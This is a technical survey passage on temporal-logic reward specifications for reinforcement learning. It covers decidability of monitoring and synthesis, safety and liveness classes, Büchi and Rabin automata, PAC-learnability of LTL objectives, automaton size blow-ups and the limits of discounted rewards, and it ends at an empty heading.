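Olivieri and colleagues argue that comparing values across steps is "neither natural nor beneficial for reward specification". Winkler (2025), in *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)*, considers such comparisons crucial for describing how a system changes over time. For rewards in general, Winkler's view is more convincing. A smooth car ride, for example, naturally requires a limit on how far the steering angle may change between steps. A designer who uses the restricted fragment can add the previous angle to the environment's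 state and compare the two angles there. The rewards will be correct, but a satisfiability check will treat the angles as unrelated and may report that a specification is satisfiable when no real run can meet it.

Olivieri and colleagues ran experiments in two simulated environments, a car in a parking lot and a robot arm with two joints. In the simplest parking task, the car had to pass within 0.03 units of a checkpoint and then reach a goal. Harder versions added a second checkpoint, with the two visited in either order, or required the car to park facing the right way. They compared a standard learning algorithm with versions that also learned from other automaton states, from failed runs treated as if their end point had been the goal, or from both. Over 20 runs, only the version that combined both learned the hardest parking task. On the robot arm, no method was best throughout. Because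 all the methods learned from the same formulas, the experiments show that agents can learn from such specifications, but not that the richer language helps them. An ordinary reward machine with a handwritten labelling function could give the same rewards, so the new language mainly saves the designer from writing that function for each task.

### Running a specification and checking it

The table shows which questions about finite traces an algorithm can always answer. The last two rows assume a decidable theory.

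| Formalism | Emptiness | Equivalence | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machines and finite automata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One counter | Yes | Yes | No |
| One stack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two or more counters | No | No | No |
| LTLf modulo theories, no comparisons between steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full LTLf modulo theories | No | No | No |

Running a specification as a monitor is much easier than answering these questions. The monitor reads one trace, and at each step it only has to update its memory and output the next reward. For example, checking whether given whole numbers satisfy a polynomial equation takes only arithmetic, but no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

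Planning can be impossible even when monitoring is trivial. Suppose an agent can only wait while a two-counter machine runs a program, one instruction per step, and gives a reward of 1 if the program halts. Each update is simple, but deciding whether the agent will ever receive the reward means deciding whether the program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

Discounting makes approximate planning possible. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 100 steps changes the return by less than 0.0003, so a planner that knows the environment can ignore it. The probability of ever completing the task has no such cut-off. In the waiting example, this probability is 0 or 1, and no fixed number of steps is always enough to tell which.

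A monitor that has to make predictions faces the same difficulty. The monitors that Donnelly and colleagues use give four verdicts. "Currently true" and "currently false" mean that the trace so far does or doesn't satisfy the specification but later events could change this, while "true" and "false" are final. To distinguish "false" from "currently false", the monitor must determine whether any continuation could still satisfy the specification, which is an emptiness question. If emptiness is undecidable for a specification language, no monitor can always give all four verdicts correctly.

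A specification can also be free of contradictions and still be impossible for the agent to guarantee. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give an example in which the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the agent then chooses a whole number y. The agent must always follow two rules:

- if x < 2, the next y must be greater than 1
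- if x ≥ 2, the current y must be less than x.

Some traces satisfy both rules, such as one where x is always 3 and y is always 2. But if the environment chooses 1 and then 2 for x, the agent needs a whole number between 1 and 2, which doesn't exist. If y could be any real number, 1.5 would work.

Winkler studies the general problem of finding a strategy that works whatever the environment does, for formulas that can compare values across steps. Her procedure returns only correct strategies, and it finds one whenever a strategy of bounded length exists. Otherwise it may run forever, though it always terminates for some restricted classes of formulas, including those without comparisons between steps. Rodríguez and colleagues look for a short explanation of why no strategy exists. Their method uses a solver to check whether the environment has a sequence of k choices that defeats every response.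 In the example, it finds none for k = 1 and the sequence 1, 2 for k = 2. Finding such a sequence proves that the agent can't guarantee the specification, but if the search fails for one value of k, a longer sequence may still succeed.

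## Safety, liveness and ω-regular objectives on infinite traces

A hospital may want its delivery robot to work indefinitely, with no last step at which to judge the result. The usual model of such a task is an infinite trace. An observer sees only a finite beginning of the trace, and so may never find out whether the robot has met the requirement.

If a robot must "deliver within 30 steps" and 30 steps pass without a delivery, it has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can repair that. If it must only "eventually deliver", no finite number of steps without a delivery breaks the rule, because the robot could still deliver at the next step.

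### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport described this distinction informally in 1977. Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985), treating a property as a set P of infinite traces.

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in P.
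- P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that turns it into a trace in P.

"Deliver within 30 steps" and "never collide" are safety properties, while "eventually deliver" and "keep delivering forever" are liveness properties. A safety violation always happens at an identifiable step, but a liveness property may not be fulfilled at any single step, since delivering forever requires infinitely many deliveries.

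These definitions allow any sequence of labels as a continuation, even one the environment cannot produce. A robot permanently stuck on a shelf will never deliver, but its trace so far still has a continuation that contains a delivery. So "eventually deliver" is a liveness property even if the robot can get permanently stuck.

Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel and must not collide before it does:

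¬collision U delivery.

The requirement that a robot eventually deliver without colliding first is the intersection of a safety property, "no collision before the first delivery", and a liveness property, "eventually deliver". It is not itself a liveness property, because an early collision violates it permanently. Nor is it a safety property, because a robot that waits at the dock forever violates it even though it could still deliver at any point.

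Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way. Given P, let C be the set of traces whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. C is the smallest safety property containing P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside C. Both C and L contain P, and any trace in both must be in P, so their intersection is P.

L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If the trace has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. Otherwise, all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L.

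For the robot, C is "no collision before the first delivery", and L is ◇(delivery ∨ collision). This L is weaker than "eventually deliver", but both have the same intersection with C, so the liveness part of a requirement is not unique.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that at least two different steps are possible. For example, "never collide" is the intersection of these two:

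- never collide, or do nothing but pick up parcels from some point on
- never collide, or do nothing but deliver parcels from some point on.

No trace can end in both ways, so a trace that satisfies both must be free of collisions. The existence of a split alone is therefore not very informative. Splitting off the safety part is useful because safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove a safety property, an engineer finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, the engineer usually finds a quantity, such as the remaining distance to the office, that keeps falling until the good event happens.

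The distinction also helps designers notice missing requirements. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives the example of a rule that no two processes may use a shared resource at once. A program that never lets any process use the resource satisfies the rule. Similarly, a robot that never leaves the dock satisfies "never collide".

### The Manna–Pnueli classes

Liveness covers both the requirement to deliver at least once and the requirement to keep delivering forever. Manna and Pnueli's classification separates these by how many prefixes of an infinite trace must belong to a given set Φ of finite traces. If Φ contains the finite traces that end with a delivery, requiring at least one prefix in Φ gives "eventually deliver", and requiring infinitely many gives "deliver again and again forever".

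| Class | Beginnings that must be in Φ | Robot example | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | Never collide | □¬collision |
| Guarantee | At least one | Deliver at least once | ◇delivery |
| Obligation | Combinations of safety and guarantee | Deliver exactly once | ◇delivery ∧ □(delivery → ○□¬delivery) |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many | Deliver again and again forever | □◇delivery |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | At some point, return to the dock for good | ◇□dock |
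| Reactivity | Combinations of recurrence and persistence | If requests never stop, deliveries never stop | □◇request → □◇delivery |

"Combinations" here means combinations with "and", "or" and "not". The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and the negation of a recurrence property is a persistence property. Each of the four basic classes is closed under "and" and "or" (Manna, 2009, *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*). For example, "deliver forever and recharge forever" is a single recurrence property, because it requires infinitely many recharges, each after a new delivery.

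The classes overlap. "Deliver at least once" is also a recurrence property and a persistence property, because "there has been a delivery by now" stays true once it becomes true. "Deliver within 30 steps" is both a safety and a guarantee property, since the first 30 steps confirm or refute it. "Deliver before any collision" is a guarantee property but is neither a safety nor a liveness property.

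A formula's class is not always obvious from its syntax. "Every request is followed by a delivery", □(request → ◇delivery), is a recurrence property because it requires infinitely many moments at which no request is outstanding. Cimatti and colleagues report that an LTL formula expresses a safety property exactly when it is equivalent to □α, and a guarantee property exactly when it is equivalent to ◇α, where α refers only to the past.

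Most requirements that engineers write are probably safety properties. The documentation of Spot, a temporal logic tool, classifies 55 common LTL patterns collected by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues in the 1990s. Of these, 37 are safety, 12 recurrence, 2 obligation, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee and 1 persistence. The 15 recurrence, reactivity and persistence patterns involve something that must happen infinitely often or remain true from some point on. The list counts each pattern once, however often engineers use it, and the patterns come from software verification rather than reinforcement learning.

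Whether a property is safety or liveness doesn't determine how much memory is needed to check it. "Never deliver more parcels than you have picked up" is a safety property, because the first surplus delivery violates it permanently. But no finite automaton can check it unless there is a limit on how many parcels the robot can hold.

### Büchi and Rabin automata

For example, an automaton can have two states, *idle* and *served*. A step with a delivery leads to *served*, and any other step leads to *idle*. If *served* is the accepting state, the automaton accepts the finite traces that end with a delivery.

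A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. If *served* is the accepting state, the two-state automaton accepts exactly the traces with infinitely many deliveries.

A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (A, R) of sets of states. It accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state in A infinitely often and visits every state in R only finitely often. The pair ({*served*}, ∅) reproduces the Büchi condition. With the pair ({*idle*}, {*served*}) instead, the same two-state automaton accepts exactly the traces with finitely many deliveries.

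No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces with finitely many deliveries. Suppose one did. On steps without deliveries, it must eventually reach an accepting state, because a trace with no deliveries is acceptable. After one delivery and enough further steps without deliveries, it must reach an accepting state again, because a trace with one delivery is also acceptable. Repeating this forever produces a trace with infinitely many deliveries that the automaton accepts, which contradicts the assumption.

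A nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may have several possible next states, can accept traces with finitely many deliveries by guessing when the last delivery has happened and rejecting if another follows. In an MDP, the policy has to make such guesses without knowing the future, so a poorly chosen automaton can lower the probability of success a policy can achieve. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, note that deterministic automata never cause this problem. Some nondeterministic ones don't either, and researchers call these "good for MDPs".

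Deterministic Rabin automata and nondeterministic Büchi automata accept the same sets of infinite traces, the ω-regular languages. When an ω-regular property is split into a safety part and a liveness part, both parts are also ω-regular. Manolios and Trefler report that Alpern and Schneider showed how to split any Büchi automaton into one automaton for each part.

LTL expresses only some ω-regular languages. Cimatti and colleagues note that LTL corresponds to counter-free automata on infinite traces, so, like LTLf, it can't count modulo a fixed number. A three-state Büchi automaton can require Anna to work every odd-numbered shift forever without constraining the other shifts, but no LTL formula over the same labels can.

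### Cutting an endless task to a finite trace

On a finite trace, □◇delivery (recurrence) and ◇□delivery (persistence) are equivalent, because each holds exactly when the robot delivers at the last step. On a 1,000-step trace, both formulas therefore accept a robot that delivers only on the last step and reject one that delivers on every step except the last.

A designer could instead limit the gaps between deliveries by requiring at least one delivery in every 30 steps. This safety property is strictly stronger than endless delivery. A robot that delivers at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never stops delivering, but its gaps eventually exceed any limit.

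The difference is greater when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot attempts one delivery per step, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9. With probability 1, it makes infinitely many deliveries. The probability of 30 failures in a row from any given step is only 10⁻³⁰, but an endless trace contains such a streak with probability 1. The robot therefore satisfies □◇delivery with probability 1 and the 30-step limit with probability 0.

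Over a working life of a million steps, the same robot breaks the 30-step limit with probability less than 10⁻²³. A designer who cares about gaps can therefore impose the limit for a fixed working life. The infinite formula is useful when the designer can't specify a limit or a working life, but it accepts delays of any finite length.

### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety specifications. Their proof relies on one very unlikely transition. Suppose a patrolling robot must never collide. It starts on loop A, and before each lap it can stay on A or switch permanently to loop B. In building 1, loop A is safe and each lap of B has a collision risk of δ. In building 2, the risks are swapped.

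A robot that repeats a risky lap forever collides with probability 1, however small δ is. Let x be the probability that a policy stays on A forever if no collision happens. The policy succeeds with probability x in building 1 and at most 1 − x in building 2. The optimum is 1 in both buildings, so no policy comes within, say, 0.4 of it in both.

Suppose a learning algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 0.9, it outputs at most 1,000 policies that are not within 0.4 of the optimum. The guarantee must hold for every δ, so let δ be 1 in 20,000. The first 2,001 laps in either building are then collision-free with probability above 0.9. Without a collision, the algorithm receives the same observations as it would in a third building where both loops are safe.

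Each of the first 2,001 policies is bad for building 1 or building 2, or both. So at least 1,001 are bad for the same building, and no sequence of outputs can keep the promise for both buildings. But in each building, the algorithm must keep its promise without a collision with probability at least 0.8. Its outputs in the third building would therefore have to keep the promise for building 1 with probability at least 0.8 and for building 2 with probability at least 0.8, which is impossible. Promising a larger number doesn't help, because the same argument works with a smaller δ.

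Alur and colleagues say that a modified proof covers the requirement of eventually reaching a goal. For example, if reaching the goal requires opening a door that opens on one attempt in a billion, it will usually take a very large number of attempts to distinguish that door from a locked one.

In 2021, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin independently proved that an LTL objective has an algorithm with a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary. An objective is finitary if, for some number H, the first H steps always settle whether the trace satisfies it. Yang's *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (2025) presents this theorem as part of a more general theory.

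In the Manna–Pnueli classification, the finitary objectives are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. If a property is both, every infinite trace has a finite prefix that determines whether the trace satisfies it. If no single prefix length H were enough for all traces, there would be undecided prefixes of every length. Since each step has only finitely many possible labels, some infinite trace would then have only undecided prefixes, which is a contradiction.

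Finitary objectives are learnable because small errors in the transition probabilities have limited effects. If the learner's estimate of the chance of a collision is off by at most 0.0001 at each step, its estimate of the chance of a collision within 30 steps is off by at most 0.003. But over an endless run, an arbitrarily small error can change the probability of success from 1 to 0. Discounted rewards also limit the effect of errors, because distant steps add little to the total. Under Yang's general criterion, which covers both finitary objectives and discounted rewards, an objective is PAC-learnable if it is computable and continuous. Continuity means roughly that a long enough beginning of the trace determines the objective's value to any desired accuracy.

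### Knowledge that restores guarantees

A known lower bound on the transition probabilities is enough to restore a guarantee. Suppose the learner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. If a loop carried any risk of collision, the probability of completing 1,000 laps without one would be below 0.00005, so after 1,000 such laps the learner can treat the loop as safe.

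Perez and colleagues measure more directly how long a learner must watch, using the ε-recurrence time T. Under any fixed policy that depends only on the current state, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. For such a policy, T is the number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such number over all deterministic stationary policies. In the patrol example, T grows as δ shrinks.

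Given T, their algorithm builds a model of the environment combined with the automaton for the objective. Until it has tried an action in a state often enough, it assumes that the action is certain to succeed, which encourages exploration. It repeatedly computes the best policy for this model, follows that policy for T steps and updates the model. It stops once every action that the policy can take within T steps has been tried often enough. With high probability, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the optimum, and the number of samples is polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, and the required accuracy and confidence.

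If the learner knows only the smallest positive transition probability p and the number of states n, Perez and colleagues prove that

T ≤ 2n log(ε/2) / log(1 − pⁿ).

With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 295,000 steps for four states and more than 700 billion for ten. The guarantee holds, but it may be useless in practice unless the designer has a better estimate of T. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the run must follow one unlikely path through every state. Many environments settle into their long-run behaviour far sooner.

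Perez and colleagues also mention a 2014 algorithm by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu that needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. This knowledge is enough in the patrol example, because it identifies the safe loop, but it can't be enough in general. Suppose a robot has two keys for a jammed door and may keep trying. On each attempt, the first key opens the door with probability δ and breaks the lock with probability δ², and the second does the reverse. Both keys have the same possible outcomes, and for small δ nearly every attempt with either key changes nothing. But with repeated attempts, the first key almost always opens the door, while the second almost always breaks the lock.

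A learner can still converge without any such knowledge. Alur and colleagues had left open whether there is an algorithm whose policies always approach the optimum in the limit for LTL objectives. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that one exists for all ω-regular objectives, by translating them into rewards. Earlier methods needed a parameter whose correct value depends on the unknown probabilities, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* criticises such methods because designers can't tell how to set it. An algorithm that converges in the limit avoids this dependence, but convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that the robot's policy will be good by any particular time.

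Yang proposes approximating an unlearnable objective by a sequence of learnable ones. "No collision in the first n laps" is learnable for every n, and as n grows, a policy's probability of satisfying it approaches its probability of never colliding. Endless delivery requires taking the probability of at least m deliveries within n steps and letting first n, then m, go to infinity. The learner can't determine how large n must be for the best policy under the approximation to be optimal for the original objective. But a designer who cares only about the first 1,000 laps doesn't need to know this. If a lap of the risky loop causes a collision once in a billion times, choosing it lowers the probability of 1,000 safe laps by only about one in a million.

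## How large a specification becomes in each formalism

Two formalisms can express the same tasks and still need descriptions of very different lengths. For example, an LTLf formula that fits on one line may need an automaton with more states than any computer could store. A larger machine makes learning harder, because the agent may have to learn about every combination of environment state and machine state.

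### Visiting rooms in any order

Suppose the delivery robot must visit k rooms in any order. The formula needs one clause per room:

◇room₁ ∧ ◇room₂ ∧ … ∧ ◇roomₖ.

A deterministic automaton for the task of visiting all k rooms has to track which rooms the robot has visited. If one trace visits room r and another doesn't, a continuation that visits every room except r completes the task after the first trace but not after the second. Each set of visited rooms therefore needs its own state, so the automaton needs 2ᵏ states, which is 1,024 for ten rooms and more than a million for twenty.

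A designer can avoid writing out all these states by giving each room its own two-state automaton and running the automata side by side. Ten rooms then take 20 states to write down, and a program can store the combined state in ten bits. The learner may still meet all 1,024 combinations, which in a building with 100 locations gives up to 102,400 pairs of location and combination. Some layouts allow fewer combinations. If the rooms lie one after another along a one-way corridor, only 11 sets of visited rooms can occur.

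The most direct way to specify a history-dependent reward is to list the reward for every history. Even a table that records only labels needs 11²⁰ rows, or about 7 × 10²⁰, for histories of 20 steps, because each step has 11 possibilities (one of the ten rooms, or none). The reward machine needs 11 transitions from each of its 1,024 states, or 11,264 in total, and it works for histories of any length.

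A table that lists a reward for every trace can represent any reward function, but most reward functions have no short description in any formalism. With two possible labels, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, traces of 20 steps. If each trace earns either 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible tables but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than a million bits, so almost every table needs at least a million bits in any notation. Formulas and machines are useful because the tasks people want are much more regular than a typical table.

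### A delivery exactly n steps before the end

Write *last* for ¬○true, which holds only at the last step, and ○ⁿ for n "next" operators in a row. The requirement that a delivery happen exactly n steps before the end is then

◇(delivery ∧ ○ⁿ *last*).

The trace could end at any step, so the state of a deterministic automaton must record whether a delivery happened at the latest step and at each of the n steps before it. If two traces differ j steps back, that difference will be n steps back after n − j more steps, where it determines the verdict. The smallest deterministic automaton therefore has 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, or 2,048 for n = 10.

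A nondeterministic automaton needs only 12 states for n = 10, because it can guess at some delivery that exactly ten steps remain and then count them. A reward machine can't guess like this, because it has to output a definite reward at each step.

Sometimes a different reward removes the need for this memory. Suppose a customer pays 1 exactly ten steps after each delivery. A reward machine that reproduces these payments needs 1,024 states to record which of the previous ten steps had a delivery. But if the robot runs forever and γ = 0.9, a payment of 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35) on delivery gives each run the same discounted return as the delayed payments, and a machine with one state can make that payment.

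### Ending on a code scanned before

The third family reaches the doubly exponential worst case, in which the number of states grows like 2^(2ⁿ). At each step the robot scans a parcel's code, which consists of n yes-or-no facts p₁, …, pₙ. It must finish on a code that it has scanned before:

◇(¬*last* ∧ (p₁ ↔ ◇(*last* ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ ◇(*last* ∧ pₙ))).

The formula is true when, at some step before the last, every fact has the same truth value as at the last step. Each extra fact adds one clause, so the formula's length is proportional to n, the number of facts.

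Any code might be the final one, so a deterministic automaton has to store the set of codes scanned so far. There are 2ⁿ codes, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. The automaton also has to record whether the latest code was a repeat, so it needs exactly 2^(2ⁿ + 1) − 1 states. That is 511 for n = 3, 131,071 for n = 4 and about 8.6 billion for n = 5.

| Task, with n = 10 | States of a nondeterministic automaton | States of the smallest deterministic automaton |
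|---|---|---|
| Visit n rooms in any order | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Deliver exactly n steps before the end | 12 | 2,048 |
| End on an n-bit code scanned before | 1,026 | more than 10³⁰⁸ |

The last automaton is too large to write out, but a program can easily simulate it on a single run by keeping a list of the codes scanned so far. Its size is a problem for a planner that has to go through all the states, or for a learner that treats each set of codes as a separate situation.

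### Why past formulas avoid one exponential

The usual translation from LTLf to a deterministic automaton has two stages, each of which can increase the size exponentially. The first stage produces a nondeterministic automaton. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) gives a direct construction that also works for LDLf. Each state is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace has to satisfy, and there are at most exponentially many such sets. For φ U ψ, the automaton branches nondeterministically on whether ψ holds now or only later. The second stage removes the nondeterminism by tracking all the branches at once. Each state of the deterministic automaton is then a set of states of the first one, so the number of states can grow exponentially again.

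An automaton that checks a formula about the past never has to guess, because the formula's truth depends only on what has already happened. "Previously φ" is true now if φ was true one step ago. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one step ago. The automaton therefore only has to store the current truth value of each subformula. With s subformulas, it needs at most 2ˢ states plus a start state.

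This advantage can disappear if the past formula is much longer than the future one. For ten-bit codes, the smallest automaton in the third family has 2¹⁰²⁵ − 1 states. A past formula for the same task therefore needs at least 1,025 different subformulas, whereas the future formula has one short clause for each of the ten facts.

A task can also have a short past formula but no short LTLf formula. One example is "Some later code repeats the first one". If it had a short LTLf formula, replacing each future operator with its past counterpart would give a short past formula for the reversed task, which is to end on a code scanned before, and no such formula exists.

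Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2025) introduced these two families in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* and concluded that each logic can be exponentially shorter than the other. Their proof includes a mistaken lemma that even a nondeterministic automaton needs doubly exponentially many states to detect two equal codes anywhere in a trace. About 2ⁿ states are enough, because the automaton can guess which code will recur and check for its second occurrence. The argument above doesn't use the lemma, so both of their conclusions stand.

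The best general translation from LTLf to past formulas that Artale and colleagues report is triply exponential. It builds a nondeterministic automaton, makes it deterministic and then turns the result into a past formula. The worst case thus lies between one exponential and three. The worst case is known exactly for a fragment with "next" and "eventually" but no "until". Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *A Singly Exponential Transformation of LTL[X, F] into Pure Past LTL* gave a singly exponential translation for this fragment, and Geatti and Montanari (2024), in *Succinctness of Cosafety Fragments of LTL via Combinatorial Proof Systems*, proved it optimal.

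A similar trade-off exists on infinite traces. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) studies PPLTL+, a logic that applies past formulas to the finite prefixes of an infinite trace, as the Manna–Pnueli classes do. PPLTL+ expresses the same properties as LTL, and either can be exponentially shorter, depending on the property. Finding a strategy that works whatever the environment does takes at most exponential time for a PPLTL+ formula but can take doubly exponential time for an LTL formula. A designer who can state a task equally briefly in both logics therefore has a reason to prefer PPLTL+.

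### Bounds for other translations

| Translation | Growth in the worst case |
|---|---|
| LTLf or LDLf to a nondeterministic automaton | Exponential |
| LTLf or LDLf to a deterministic automaton | Doubly exponential |
| Pure-past LTL or LDL to a deterministic automaton | Exponential |
| LTL to a deterministic Rabin automaton | Doubly exponential |
| LTLf to pure-past LTL, or the reverse | At least exponential, at most triply exponential |
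| Counter-free automaton on finite traces to pure-past LTL | At most exponential |
| Counter-free deterministic automaton on infinite traces to LTL | At most triply exponential |

*A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) shows that adding past operators to LTL does not change the bound for Rabin automata. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) gives translations to limit-deterministic Büchi automata and deterministic parity automata with optimal growth in size.

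Restricting the property doesn't always make the automaton smaller either. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) notes that the doubly exponential lower bound for LTL holds even for properties that are both safety and guarantee properties. These are the finitary objectives, the only LTL objectives with PAC guarantees, so an objective can be learnable in principle and still need a doubly exponential automaton. The paper also shows that automata whose nondeterministic choices can be resolved from the past alone are still doubly exponential in the worst case.

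Much less is known about turning automata back into formulas. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gave the triply exponential upper bound in the last row. Before that, no fixed number of exponentials was known to be enough. No one has proved that formula length must grow faster than linearly with the size of the automaton, so the formulas needed could be far shorter than this bound.

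Nondeterministic automata can also lose their advantage when a finite-trace task is applied to an endless run. Suppose a robot runs forever and succeeds if some finite prefix of its run satisfies an LTLf formula. It fails if every finite prefix violates the formula. Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, proved that even a nondeterministic Büchi automaton that recognizes the failed runs may need doubly exponentially many states. Checking that a controller always succeeds can therefore take exponential memory if the controller runs forever, but takes only polynomial memory if it stops by itself.

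### What translation tools find

Most formulas that people write seem to produce automata far smaller than the worst case. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) describe automata from LTLf formulas as "often quite small in practice" in *DeepDFA*. Six states are enough for one of their tasks, which has much the same structure as collecting a parcel and a letter in either order before going to the office.

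*On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) compares the smallest automata for LTLf formulas with those for the same formulas reversed into the past. The tests used 1,000 random combinations of formulas and three families of two-player games. In theory, the automata for the reversed formulas can be exponentially smaller. In many of the random cases, the two automata were about the same size, and where the reversed formula's automaton was smaller, it was not exponentially smaller. In the counter games, both automata grew exponentially with the number of bits in the counter, and the original formula's automaton was smaller.

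These results suggest that switching to past formulas rarely makes the automaton much smaller. However, a program produced the past formulas by reversing formulas written about the future, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks that a designer would naturally describe in terms of the past. Reversing a formula also reverses the task it describes, so the comparison does not measure how automaton size differs when the same task is written in both logics.

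Translation still fails for some specifications. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used 1,145 specifications from a synthesis competition, each a conjunction of 2 to 50 parts. Its tool translated the parts separately with Spot, and this step exceeded the 300-second limit in 30 cases (2.6%). So the parts are usually manageable on their own, but combining small automata can still produce a large one, as happens with the ten two-state automata for the rooms.

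Tools therefore differ mainly in how they combine the parts. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes two existing approaches. One lists every state and minimises the automaton after each combination, which keeps it small but becomes slow. The other encodes the states in bits and never minimises, which is fast at first but leaves a great many unnecessary states. The paper's tool starts with the first approach and switches to the second when minimising becomes too slow. It used less time and memory than earlier tools and produced automata close to the minimum size.

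For infinite traces, the simpler classes of properties allow similar methods. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives a new translation for obligation properties, which combine safety and guarantee properties. Deterministic automata for obligations can be minimised almost as easily as automata on finite traces. On 494 formulas, the new version of Spot was much faster than the old one, and guaranteeing the smallest automaton added almost no time. At least 262 of the 959 different LTL specifications in the competition's collection are obligations.

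The remaining specifications may include recurrence or persistence, for which minimisation is harder. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) breaks an LTL formula into parts that translate into ordinary finite automata, so a tool can minimise each part. Rewriting the formula into a suitable form can make it exponentially longer, but the full translation to a deterministic automaton stays within the doubly exponential bound.

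## Discounted, total and average rewards against temporal objectives

A reward machine that runs forever outputs an infinite sequence of rewards, and to compare policies we have to turn each sequence into a single number. Besides the discounted return, two common choices are the total reward, which is the undiscounted sum, and the limit-average reward, which is the long-run mean reward per step.

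A one-state machine gives a reward of 1 for each delivery. The table applies it to five endless runs, with γ = 0.99, and compares the results with the requirement to keep delivering forever.

| Deliveries | Discounted | Total | Limit average | Is □◇delivery true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At step 1 only | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| At each of the first 100 steps, then never | 63.4 | 100 | 0 | No |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 6.4 | ∞ | 0 | Yes |
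| At every tenth step | 9.6 | ∞ | 0.1 | Yes |
| At every step | 100 | ∞ | 1 | Yes |

The discounted reward is higher for a robot that stops after 100 deliveries than for one that delivers every tenth step forever. The limit average is the same for a robot whose deliveries become ever rarer as for one that stops. The total reward separates these runs correctly unless outcomes are random.

### A slow door and a fast hatch

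Discounting fails even for the simpler requirement of reaching the office once. Suppose the robot can use a stiff door, which opens on each attempt with probability 0.001, or a hatch, which works with probability 0.2 and otherwise locks the robot out permanently. With unlimited attempts, the door opens with probability 1. If arriving earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the value V of the door satisfies V = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.99V, so

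V = 0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

The hatch is worth 0.20, so the optimal policy accepts an 80% chance of never arriving.

A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance of the run ending after each step. The run is then about ten times as likely to end on a given step as the door is to open. Alur and colleagues use the equivalence between discounting and ending the run to replace discount factors that vary by state with a single one.

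Safety has the same problem. Suppose a collision gives a reward of −1. A patrol route with a 0.1% risk of collision at each step is worth about −0.09, although a robot that stays on it is certain to collide eventually. A route with a 20% risk on the first step and none afterwards is worth less, −0.20, although the robot has an 80% chance of never colliding.

The door would rank above the hatch with any discount factor γ above about 0.996. If the door opened on one attempt in a million, γ would have to exceed 0.999996, and no single γ below 1 is high enough for every door.

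A more elaborate reward doesn't help, because no discounted reward machine preserves optimality for reaching a goal under all transition probabilities, as Alur and colleagues proved. In essence, their proof starts with a hatch that always works and a door that never opens. The hatch is the only way in, so going through it must have a higher return than standing at the door forever, by some margin ε. Suppose instead that the door opens very rarely and the hatch fails very rarely. For as many steps as we like, the robot almost certainly receives the same rewards as before, and discounting makes all later rewards negligible. We can therefore keep the change in each value below ε/2. The hatch still has the higher value, although the door now leads to the office with probability 1 and the hatch doesn't.

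The argument does not require the machine to have finitely many states, so it also covers discounted rewards that depend on the whole history. It covers recurrence too, if the robot makes a delivery at every step once it is in the office.

Discounted rewards can express requirements with a fixed deadline. For "deliver within 30 steps" with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward machine can give a reward of 1/0.99²⁹, about 1.34, at step 30 if there has been a delivery. The expected return then equals the probability of success. The same method works for every finitary objective, since a fixed number of steps always determines whether a run satisfies it.

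### Choosing a discount factor for a known environment

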